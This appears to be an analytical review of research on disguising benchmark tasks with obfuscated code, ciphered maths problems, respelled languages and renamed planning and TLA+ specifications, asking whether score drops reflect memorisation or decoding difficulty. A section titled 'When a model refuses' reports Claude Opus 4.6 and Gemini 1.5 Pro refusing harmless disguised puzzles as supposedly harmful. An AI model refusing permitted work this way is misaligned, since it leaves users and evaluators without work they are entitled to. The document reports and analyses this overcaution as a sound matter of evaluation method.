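As techniques were added, the match in wording fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The meaning score fell less. The score of ChatDEOB, a model fine-tuned to remove disguises, fell from 78.24% at level 1 to 58.30% at level 6, or about 4 points for each added technique. The score of ReCopilot, which was trained on other kinds of work with compiled programs, fell from 74.18% to 54.62%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at level 6, with 62.89%.

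These percentages measure similarity to the original code, not the share of programs solved. At level 1, the disguised code already averaged 71.65% for meaning before any model tried to restore it, so ChatDEOB's 78.24% was less than 7 points better than doing nothing. Even unrelated programs score well above zero because they share brackets, common commands and typical inputs. The wording score may have levelled off because the last few techniques did little further harm, or because the restored code already had little more in common with the original than any two programs would.

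DeepSeek-R1's lead at level 6 may show that step-by-step reasoning helps with layered disguises, but it may also be due to the model's size. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the two specialised models have 7 billion each. Its lead therefore does not necessarily contradict the small effect of reasoning on the security puzzles, where the same model was tested with more or less reasoning under a tight token limit.

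### People reading disguised code

People are a useful comparison because they are unlikely to have memorised the programs. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science students 12 questions each. Each question showed a short Python or JavaScript function and an input, and asked for the output. The students had 75 minutes and could use paper and pencil, but could not run the code. Each of the 20 functions had several versions, and no student saw more than one version of it.

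The students answered 40.5% of the questions correctly when the code was undisguised. Uninformative names lowered this by 1.78 points, an altered order of execution by 6.31, and both together by 9.37. The combined drop is only 1.28 points larger than the sum of the separate drops (8.09), so the two effects look almost additive.

With only 106 to 131 answers for each version, the study can't support that conclusion. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% range for the interaction would run from about −16 to +18 points. The joint drop of 9.37 points could also be due to chance.

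The pooled figures also conceal opposite results in the two languages:

| Version | JavaScript (% correct) | Python (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Uninformative names | 21.3 | 52.5 |
| Altered order of execution | 25.8 | 42.6 |
| Both | 15.9 | 48.2 |

In JavaScript, the two changes lowered students' scores by 22.0 and 17.5 points separately and by 27.4 together, an interaction of about −12. The joint drop is too large to attribute to chance, so disguising code can make it harder even for people who have no memory of it. In Python, students did better on every disguised version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names encouraged quick guesses, and that removing them made students trace the code more carefully. That could be true, but the 15-point improvement from renaming could also be due to chance, and each language had only ten functions.

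Students spent an average of 140 seconds on an undisguised function and about a minute longer on a disguised one, but heavier disguises added little further time. Very slow answers were often wrong. Unlike the agents, whose tool calls kept increasing with each kind of clutter, the students seem to have switched once from skimming to careful tracing, then given up or made mistakes when tracing became too hard.

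### When effects add, multiply or saturate

Whether the damage from several changes compounds depends partly on what an evaluator measures. For the security agents, the extra tool calls roughly added up but the failures compounded, because the work increased gradually while agents failed abruptly when they reached the token limit. Any fixed limit, such as a cap on time or messages, can have this effect. The solve rate is most likely to fall additively when each change is small and the tasks vary widely in how much of the limit they leave unused, because each increase in work then pushes about the same number of tasks over the limit.

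Damage can also compound without such a limit. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of small text changes, such as typos and stray quotation marks, to multiple-choice exam questions that a model answered with a single letter. For Qwen3-8B, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone, and the two changes in a pair rarely cancelled each other out. Text usually contains more clues than a reader needs, so a model may cope with losing one clue but fail when a second change removes the clue it relied on instead. However, the 45% figure is the worst among many pairs and comes from one small model.

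The order of the changes also mattered for Qwen3-8B. In code, order can affect the resulting variant. For example, useless functions inserted before everything is renamed can be renamed too, while those inserted afterwards keep their original names. The security puzzles always used the same order, so they don't show how much order matters for agents.

When each change adds a separate chance to fail, we would expect the success rates to multiply. For example, an agent might have to decompress a program and then find the relevant line in it, with some risk of failure at each step. If those risks are independent, the chance of completing both steps is the product of the chances of completing each one. Measured in percentage points, the combined effect may look like saturation, because only attempts that succeed at the first step can fail at the second. Comparing the share of successes lost at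 each step avoids this mistake.

True saturation occurs when two changes remove the same help. In large repositories, for instance, Chen and colleagues found that combined changes lowered performance by less than the sum of their separate effects for all three models they tested this way. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming alone lowered performance as much as all the disguises together. Without the names that led it to the right file, an agent has to search anyway, so reordering that file's contents may make the task little harder.

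## Does deep obfuscation test understanding or the ability to undo the disguise?

On the security puzzles, encrypting and compressing the program lowered scores more than any other single change. An agent that failed such a version may not have known how to solve the puzzle, or it may not have managed to decode the program. The score is the same in both cases. This problem affects every disguise that the solver has to undo, because the task then requires both decoding and solving.

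If nobody can solve the variant without decoding it, the chance of success is a product:

chance of solving the variant = chance of decoding it × chance of solving it once decoded.

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of maths problems in plain text, and decodes 60% of them correctly when they are in cipher. If it solves the decoded problems as well as before, it scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Its score drops 36 points even though it is no worse at maths. Another model might also score 90% in plain text and 54% in cipher, but because it decodes every problem and then solves only 54% of them.

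Multiplying a model's decoding rate by its score on the original problems can give a misleading estimate of its score on the disguised ones, because the problems it decodes may be easier than average. Long problems, for instance, are often harder both to decode and to solve. Suppose a test has 50 short problems, of which a model can decode 90% and solve 90% in plain text, and 50 long ones, of which it can decode 30% and solve 50%. Its average decoding rate is 60% and its plain-text score is 70%, so the estimate is 42%. The model would actually solve 48%, because most of the problems it decodes are short and easier to solve.

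Decoding can also use up tokens that the model needs for solving, which makes the product too high. Some solvers skip the decoding. Agents solved three of the security puzzles by running the program without reading it, and a model might recognise a famous problem from a few recovered words.

### Competition problems in grids and ciphers

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguises problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a demanding American school maths competition, using 13 changes that a program can reverse exactly. The lightest changes put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, or replace words with their opposites and define each replacement in the prompt. Others reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, or mix the problem with a second one, sometimes letter by letter. The heaviest write the text in a zigzag or around the edge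 of a rectangle.

For every change except "not not", the prompt explained the rule in plain English and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem. The models therefore only had to follow instructions, not break a cipher.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All the models handled the word replacements fairly well. The worst results came from changes that scatter a word's letters and break up familiar tokens. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on some of these.

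Two of the grids show how much depends on the decoding step. Both contain the message "ADD TWO TO X", with dots for spaces:

```
Horizontal      Vertical

ADD.            A.T
.OWT            DOO
TO.X            DW.
                .TX
```

In the horizontal grid, the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. In the vertical grid, it runs down the first column and up the second. Each grid is the other flipped over its diagonal, so a person can read either easily. But a language model receives the characters row by row. In the horizontal grid, "ADD" and "TO" are intact and "TWO" is backwards. In the vertical grid, neighbouring letters of the message are usually a whole row apart, so the model has to count columns to reassemble it.

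On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal grid and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The problems, the answers and anything the models remembered about them were the same for both grids, so Gemini's 34-point gap must come from decoding or its side effects. If Gemini solved the problems it decoded equally often with either grid, it decoded only about two thirds as many vertical grids as horizontal ones.

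Golikov and colleagues attribute the gap to training on left-to-right text. That is plausible, but the token limit may also have contributed, because any answer that reached 32,000 tokens counted as a failure. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and solved none of them.

Decoding may make the maths harder even when it succeeds. In a separate test without disguises, the researchers asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row and marked only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem when others came before it. Decoding also fills the model's working text before the maths begins, so a model might restore a problem perfectly and still solve it less often than the original.

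GPT-5.4's small loss shows that it can undo these disguises. The loss is much weaker evidence about memorisation, because a model that has restored the original text can also recall a stored answer to it. Reversible disguises are therefore a poor test of memory for the models that are best at reversing them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by changing the names or numbers before encoding the task, so that the decoded text still differs from the original. Honarvar and colleagues did this when they changed names in some programs before compressing them.

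### When a model refuses

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% in the same test, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but mainly because it refused to answer. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the disguised problems as attempts to hide forbidden requests in a code, which people sometimes do. They didn't test this explanation.

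In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) had a similar experience with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused to solve their disguised planning puzzles on the grounds that answering would be harmful. They left its result blank instead of recording a zero.

Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when testing whether a model will do a task, but not when testing whether it can. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 disguised tasks and solves 45 of the others. It has solved 45% of all the tasks and 90% of those it attempted. The 90% figure may overstate its ability, since it may have refused the most heavily disguised tasks, so an evaluator should report both.

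### New spellings for unfamiliar languages

Some deep disguises don't need decoding. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the grammar from these and translates new sentences. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning, so the researchers changed the language's spelling but kept its grammar.

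They couldn't swap letters at random, as one of the puzzles, on Turkish, shows. The Turkish ending for "without" changes to suit the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, with two more forms for the other vowels. A valid respelling can exchange e with o and i with u, because this keeps each pair together:

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | ov |
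| homeless | evsiz | ovsuz |
| salt | tuz | tiz |
| unsalted | tuzsuz | tizsiz |

The solver can find the same rule in either column. If the swap had split the pairs, the ending would no longer match the vowel before it in a natural way, and the puzzle would be much harder or impossible. Experts therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each puzzle. They also removed the language names and other clues to their origin. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps led to the solution.

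A solver can work directly with the new spelling, so its chance of success isn't the chance of decoding the text multiplied by the chance of solving the problem. The respelling is meant to block the shortcut of turning the text back into Turkish.

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, and none scored above 48% on the respelled ones. To find out whether models could answer the originals from prior knowledge, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. Without answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits and yes or no, the figures were 7% and 1%. In one case, GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

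A model can know Welsh without having memorised a puzzle about it. The scores also fell on five puzzles that the organisers had not yet published, so memorised answers can't fully explain the drop. The drop tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder puzzles, which also suggests that the models were using their knowledge of the language.

The new spelling may be harder to work with even for someone who knows neither version. Khouja and colleagues tested this by giving 172 people one of six easy puzzles each, in either its original or respelled form. People scored an average of 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions.

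The models' scores on the same six puzzles dropped by 12.8 points in one of the paper's analyses and 8.6 in another, presumably because the analyses cover different sets of models. Models trained to reason at length lost only 5.8 points, about the same as the people. On these puzzles, at least, the strange spelling could explain the reasoning models' entire drop.

The human figure is a rough guide. Adjusted for the mix of puzzles, its 95% range is about 0 to 12 points. Many participants did no better than random guessing. Some may also have used their own knowledge, since English speakers can guess words in two of the six languages, Ligurian and Umbrian.

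Respelling also changes how the text splits into tokens. To see whether this caused the drop, the researchers gave one model, Aya-23-35B, the puzzles with dashes between the letters, and then with every letter as a separate token:

| How the text was split | Original (%) | Respelled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 |

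Splitting the words didn't help with the respelled puzzles, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop. The evidence is weak, because the model solved very few puzzles in any form. Splitting also raised the share of unusable answers from 0.3% to 2.7%, which may explain part of the lower scores. When dashes were used to split the words, the gap between original and respelled puzzles almost disappeared, mainly because the originals became harder. A model probably needs familiar tokens to use what it knows about a language, so the effects of tokenisation and knowledge are hard to separate.

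### Logic in roundabout words

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, restated 1,108 puzzles in forms that were meant to be equivalent but less direct. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, covers four kinds of puzzle. These are the percentages of correct answers from two models that received no worked examples:

| Puzzle | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, restated | o4-mini, original | o4-mini, restated |
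|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 98 | 56 | 92 | 68 |
| Family relations (longest version) | 52 | 45 | 69 | 41 |
| Number series | 77 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Directions | 64 | 44 | 62 | 45 |

The paper's headline figure for GPT-5, an average fall of 27%, is relative to the original score, so the fall from 98% to 56% in formal logic counts as 43%.

Only the number series need decoding. Their digits are replaced with the names of planets or with MD5 hashes, which are long strings computed from the digits, and the prompt gives the key. The other restatements add steps to the reasoning. In one example, the original problem has a person walk 5 km north and 3 km east, while the restatement has them walk 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. The destination is the same, but the solver has to track six movements instead of two. If a model had a 5% chance of error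 on each movement, its accuracy would fall from about 90% to 74%, even if it understood both versions equally well.

The family puzzles get longer in the same way. "Brother" becomes "sister-in-law's husband" in the shorter version and a chain of five relationships in the longer one. Borah and colleagues say this adds to the solver's mental load. The restated puzzles are therefore harder by design, even when the answer is the same, so a drop in the score is weak evidence that a model was matching familiar patterns.

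In some cases the answer is not the same. The paper prints four of GPT-5's errors, one for each kind of puzzle, and three of them appear to come from faulty restatements:

- In the original logic problem, every game that sells over a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The restated version makes such sales "a necessity" for a place on the list. GPT-5 objected that a necessary condition doesn't guarantee a place, and the researchers marked it wrong.
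- In a family puzzle, "my grandfather" became "my great-grandfather's only grandson", which is a generation too late. The boy in the puzzle is then most naturally the speaker's son, as GPT-5 answered, but the key still gives "brother".
- In a direction puzzle, two people originally set off in opposite directions. The restated version leaves this out, and GPT-5 assumed that they set off in the same direction.

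In the remaining case, GPT-5 decoded the hashes correctly and worked out that the missing number was 31, but answered 141, the number that would follow the last one in the series. The score doesn't distinguish this error from a failure to decode or reason.

Four examples are too few to estimate how many questions are faulty. Two people checked the restatements, and human solvers scored up to 99% on both versions, which suggests that most questions are sound. But GPT-5 evidently lost some points because of mistakes in the test.

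The paper also argues that restating a puzzle makes a model rely more on memory. In the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a test designed to detect memorised text gave higher readings for restated logic and family puzzles than for the originals. But the restatements were new, so the model can't have memorised them. The higher readings probably had another cause, such as the restatements' repetitive wording.

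### Blocks with meaningless names

Planning researchers disguised tasks this way before most of the other tests existed. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but gives the actions and conditions misleading or random names. GPT-3 solved none of 600 puzzles with misleading names, and a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. The paper suggested that the models were relying on the meaning of the names instead of reasoning abstractly.

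By October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had found the same pattern in much stronger models. The best ordinary language model they tested solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, but all of them solved less than 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of a new set with random strings.

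Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, have since covered newer models and much harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, where the earlier sets had used three to five. They then replaced every name with a random string:

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
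|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 tasks in each form, because it doesn't use the meaning of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it even with random strings. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini solved 34 of 45 tasks with the original names and 31 with random strings.

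The tasks were new, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised their solutions, yet GPT-5 solved 53 fewer of them after the renaming. Meaningful names must have helped it in another way, perhaps by making the rules easier to follow or by prompting it to use a strategy it had learned for that kind of puzzle.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld and three other kinds of disguised puzzle from their structure alone, but it never identified the remaining four. Disguising the puzzles reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 among the kinds it recognised, and from 141 to 134 among the others. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recognising a puzzle doesn't explain the model's success with random strings. The similar losses support this conclusion, though the eight kinds of puzzle differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

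Disguising the task with random strings still made Gemini 3.1 Pro use many more reasoning tokens, and the model sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a much smaller model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle, far more than for the plain version. A low token limit could have made either model look unable to plan.

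Other failures come from handling the names themselves. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It never refused, and the additional failures were plans with badly written actions or with actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A badly written action may be only a copying mistake, while a forbidden one suggests that the model lost track of the blocks or misunderstood the rules. Counting the two separately therefore gives an evaluator more information than the solve rate alone.

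### Separating decoding from solving

Whether a test should require decoding depends on the skill it measures. Malware analysts have to undo disguises as part of their job, so a test of malware analysis should include them. A test of mathematical ability, however, should not depend on whether the model can read down a column.

Giving the model the rule, as Golikov and colleagues did, removes the need to guess the cipher. The model still has to apply the rule correctly, so the evaluator should also measure decoding directly. They can ask the model to write out the restored task before solving it, and have a program check it against the original. To compare scores fairly, they should set the model's score on the tasks it decoded correctly against its score on the originals of those same tasks. Using all the originals would bias the comparison again, because the model decodes easy tasks more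 often.

When a model decodes a problem incorrectly but still gives the right answer, it may have recognised the problem from the part it restored. A lucky guess is unlikely, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the missing part may not have been needed to solve the problem, so someone has to read these cases individually.

A decoding tool can remove most of the remaining difficulty. The evaluator already has a program that reverses the disguise and can let the model call it. This suits agents especially well, because they often run programs in their normal work. If the task was renamed before it was encoded, the tool returns the renamed version and the familiar cues stay hidden. The results for an imaginary model show how an evaluator could use this:

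| Version of the task | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Renamed but readable | 80 |
| Renamed, then encoded | 50 |
| Renamed, then encoded, with a decoding tool | 78 |

Encoding accounts for 30 points of the 40-point drop. The tool recovers 28 of those 30, so nearly all of the loss from encoding came from difficulty undoing the disguise. The evaluator should leave that decoding loss out of any estimate of memorisation. The other 10 points were lost while the task was still readable, so decoding can't explain them.

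The model could still have lost those 10 points because of awkward names rather than memorisation. To check, the evaluator can rename and encode new tasks of similar difficulty that no model could have memorised. If the model also loses 10 points on the readable versions of those tasks, the first drop gives no evidence that it had memorised the originals.

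## Does a lower score on a variant prove memorisation?

Researchers often attribute a drop in score to memorisation. *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on working out what compiled programs do, changed the names or descriptions of hacking challenges that each model had already solved. On one collection, renaming lowered GPT-5's solve rate by 30.0 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.7. The paper concluded that memorisation was present. But because the comparison included only challenges the model had already solved, the solve rate could not rise. The comparison also doesn't show how much the new names would have hurt a model that had never seen the challenges.

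Bisharat and colleagues tested this inference in *ALIAS*, a study of renamed specifications in TLA+. Engineers use the language TLA+ to describe a system's variables, its possible starting states, the steps that may change its state, and the properties it must satisfy. They then use the model checker TLC to find design errors before they build the system.

Each task gives a model an English description of a system and asks it to write the specification. The human-written originals are public on GitHub, so a model may have seen them. The researchers used the 111 tasks whose originals still passed TLC's checks after their names were replaced with random ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 attempted both versions of every task five times. Opus 4.8 passed 28.3% of the time with the original names and 18.2% with the new ones, a drop of 10.1 points (95% range 5.0 to 15.7). GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.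 On the usual reading, about a third of Opus 4.8's successes came from recall.

### A required name that the task never states

One task describes a barrier at which several processes wait for each other. Each process starts at "b0" and moves to "b1" when it arrives, and once all of them have arrived they return to "b0" together. To check an answer, TLC needs a configuration file that lists the properties by name:

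```
Original                     Renamed

INVARIANT TypeOK             INVARIANT Octvcq
PROPERTY BarrierProperty     PROPERTY Bvwcdylhaazalut
```

The description doesn't include any of these names. A model can guess `TypeOK`, a standard name in TLA+, and might come up with `BarrierProperty`, but it can't guess `Bvwcdylhaazalut`. Opus 4.8 wrote five specifications for the renamed task, and all of them failed even though they behaved correctly.

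Of the 111 tasks, 78 require at least one name that the description leaves out. On these, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, but with so few tasks that difference could be due to chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, the 78 account for 7.9 points of the 10.1-point overall drop.

Memory may still have contributed to those 7.9 points. Only 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA+ conventions, and a model that had seen the original file would have an advantage with the rest. OpenAI saw a similar advantage in SWE-bench Verified. Marking by name can therefore reward memory on the originals and fail every answer to the variants, even good ones. The resulting drop doesn't show whether a model recalled the original names or guessed them, and it is a poor measure of whether the model can write the specification.

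Names caused failures even in the original tasks. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark the tasks come from, reports that 64% of failures by three leading models were valid specifications whose names didn't match the configuration file. For example, in a task about a clock, a model called its main formula `Spec` where the file used `HC`. Supplying the required names raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate from 16% to 26%. Part of that gain may have come from extra help, because a list of required properties also shows the model what to write.

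Ordinary programming benchmarks have the same weakness. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to judge whether every reasonable repair would pass a task's tests. Both models judged that some reasonable repairs would fail in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified. In one task, the reported bug is that a date field in Django crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test accepts only a repair that returns the text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the bug report.

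When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests on the suspect Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed repairs passed. Some of those repairs were probably wrong, since 29% of failed repairs also passed when the researchers loosened the tests in the same way on tasks that neither judge had faulted. But many correct repairs had evidently failed over a detail that nobody had asked for. If a variant changes such a detail, a model that used to get it right by following convention will start to fail, even if it had memorised nothing.

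### Marking what the specification does

The *ALIAS* researchers then marked the same answers again by behaviour, using their two-way comparison of each answer with the original. Their program first tries to match the variables and constants in the two, whatever their names. In a test, the method accepted all 90 renamed originals and rejected all 105 originals containing a deliberate error. The errors were fairly easy to catch, because the researchers kept only those that changed the number of states the system could reach.

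This method works for 90 of the 111 tasks, which gives 450 answers by Opus 4.8 to each version:

| Result | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by name and by behaviour | 126 | 88 |
| Passes by name only | 17 | 8 |
| Passes by behaviour only | 47 | 71 |
| Fails both | 260 | 283 |

When answers are marked by name, passes fall from 143 to 96, a drop of 10.4 percentage points. When they are marked by behaviour, passes fall from 173 to 159, or from 38.4% to 35.3%, a drop of 3.1 points (95% range −0.9 to 7.3). GPT-5's drop shrinks from 2.4 points when marked by name to 0.0 when marked by behaviour (−3.6 to 3.3).

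Some answers that passed only when marked by name were wrong. TLC checks a property as the answer defines it, so an answer that defines `TypeOK` as "true" always passes that check. Others were probably right, such as those that used true and false where the original used 1 and 0, which the behaviour check couldn't handle. If every answer that passed either way counts as correct, Opus 4.8's drop is 5.1 points (0.4 to 10.2). Even on that generous count, marking by name caused about half of the original drop.

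The remaining drop could be anywhere from zero to 7 points. GPT-5's result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model solved only 10.9% of the tasks in either version, so its score had little room to fall.

A more direct test of memory didn't predict which tasks would lose more points after renaming. The researchers showed Opus 4.8 the first 40% of each original file, with its location on GitHub, and asked for the rest. For 46 of the 111 files, it reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly. It did the same for 25 of the renamed files, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text. After renaming, scores fell by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks whose original files it had partly reproduced, and by 11.1 points on the other 65. If recall had caused the drop, scores should have fallen more on the 46.

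### Training one copy of a model and not the other

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows which specifications were in the training data for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they controlled the exposure. They split the 111 tasks at random into halves of 55 and 56, then fine-tuned two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one on each half. Each copy trained three times on the descriptions and correct specifications in its half, and both also trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks. Every test task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. They repeated this with a larger model, Gemma 4 31B.

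The analysis is a difference in differences, which compares the drop on seen tasks with the drop on unseen ones:

difference in differences = average over tasks of [(c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that did not],

where c is the pass rate on the original task and r the pass rate on the renamed one. Gemma's results, marked by behaviour, show how it works:

| | Original (%) | Renamed (%) | Drop (points) |
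|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that saw the task | 22.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Copy that did not | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Gain from exposure (points) | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Testing only the copy that had seen the tasks could overstate the role of memory. That copy lost 4.9 points when the tasks were renamed, but the copy that hadn't seen them also lost 1.3. Memory can't explain that 1.3-point drop, and subtracting it leaves 3.6 points. The bottom row shows the same 3.6-point difference, since training on a task raised the score by 8.0 points with the original names and 4.4 with the new ones.

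The corresponding figures for both models, with 95% ranges where the paper gives them, are:

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from exposure, original names | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Gain from exposure, new names | 4.2 (1.1 to 7.8) | 4.4 |
| Disguise cost on unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Difference in differences | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

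For Qwen, the disguise itself accounts for more than half of the roughly 8-point drop on seen tasks. The share due to memory is too small to measure reliably with 90 tasks, since its range includes zero for both models. Marking by name raised the difference in differences to 5.8 points for Gemma (1.5 to 10.5). That fits the suspicion that marking by name rewards memory, because the copy trained on a task had also seen the required names.

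Economists developed difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of a policy when they can't observe what would have happened without it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to study memorisation in language models. They defined memorisation as a model's performance on a training example minus the performance it would have had without training on that example. They estimated that second figure using the change in performance on examples the model had not trained on. This works only if performance on both sets of examples would have changed by the same amount without the training, an assumption called parallel trends.

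*ALIAS* assumes that renaming would have lowered both copies' scores equally if neither had seen the task. Differences in task difficulty can't explain the result, because both copies attempt the same tasks. But the copies start from different scores, and a disguise may remove a fixed share of successes instead of a fixed number of points. Gemma's unseen copy lost 9% of its successes. If renaming removed the same share of the seen copy's 22.0% starting score, it would account for 2.0 points of the drop, leaving 2.9 points for memory instead of 3.6.

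How much the disguise itself lowers a score may also depend on training. Both copies had practised on 292 other tasks with ordinary names, so they had learned naming habits that random strings disrupt. And because the disguise lowered one model's score by 4.9 points and the other's by 1.3, it would be wrong to subtract either figure from Opus 4.8's drop.

### Familiar code and larger drops

Pass rates are a coarse measure when a model fails most tasks. A finer one is the probability the model assigns to each token of the correct specification, given the description. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. With the original names, the Qwen copy that had seen a task scored 0.34 higher than the copy that had not. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, each correct token was typically about 40% more probable. Renaming reduced the advantage to 0.18, or about 20%.

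The difference in differences is 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) and was positive for all 110 tasks the researchers could test. For Gemma, it was 0.15. This clearly shows memorisation, and by this measure renaming removed about half of its effect. Some of the loss occurred on keywords and symbols that the renaming didn't change, which suggests that the old names also helped the model recall the text around them.

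Specifications normally appear in training data as bare files from GitHub, without the benchmark's descriptions. When the researchers trained Qwen on the bare files, exposure had no measurable effect on correctness. It still affected token probabilities, but about half as much, with a difference in differences of 0.08. This kind of contamination can therefore change a model's token probabilities without noticeably raising its score.

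De Koning and colleagues looked for the same link in models whose training they didn't control. They had seven models repair bugs in Java code, before and after changes such as replacing names with synonyms or rewriting loops, with ten attempts at each version. Most of the bugs came from Defects4J, a widely used collection that the models had probably seen. For three of the models, the researchers could compare it with GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023 and were less likely to be in the training data. The drops in points, with the number of bugs in brackets, were:

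| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 (409) | −0.3 (37) | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 (349) | −1.8 (17) | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 (279) | 8.7 (15) | −2.9 |

The first two models did slightly better on the changed versions of the newer bugs, as the memory explanation predicts, but GPT-4o-mini lost more on the newer bugs than on the older ones. With only 15 to 37 newer bugs per model, none of those drops is statistically significant, and the two collections also differ in ways other than age.

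For four open-weight models, De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable each original file was to the model, using the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −log p(token | the tokens before it), averaged over the file.

A low value means that the text was predictable to the model. When the researchers sorted the bugs into five groups by this measure, all four models' scores fell most on the most predictable code. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, the rank correlation between predictability and the drop ranged from 0.165 for Llama 3.1 to 0.401 for StarCoder2, though StarCoder2's figure could be due to chance. For Gemma 2 it was 0.303, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks. For three of the four models, the drop rose again for the least predictable code, where memory is an unlikely cause. The researchers suggest that the models had low confidence on that code.

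Code may be predictable because the model has seen it, or because it is plain and repetitive enough that any programmer would find it easy. De Koning and colleagues accept that NLL alone doesn't prove memorisation. Their results show that the models' success fell most on the bugs they had originally repaired most often. If predictable files tend to contain easier bugs, the correlation could arise because the models had more successes to lose on those files.

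The way the bugs were selected also creates a drop by itself, as it does with solved maths problems, because the researchers kept only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in the original version. If a model repairs each bug 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of repairing a given bug at least once in ten attempts, and the bugs kept will show an average success rate of 15.4%. A second set of attempts on those bugs would average about 10%, a drop of more than 5 points with no change to the code. This selection could explain much of the 7.8 points that StarCoder2 lost from its original 13.9%. It can't explain Llama 3.1's fall from 35.1% to 19.1%, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired one bug in all ten original attempts and in none after the change.

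### Other causes and their controls

Before attributing a drop to memory, an evaluator has to deal with several other possible causes:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
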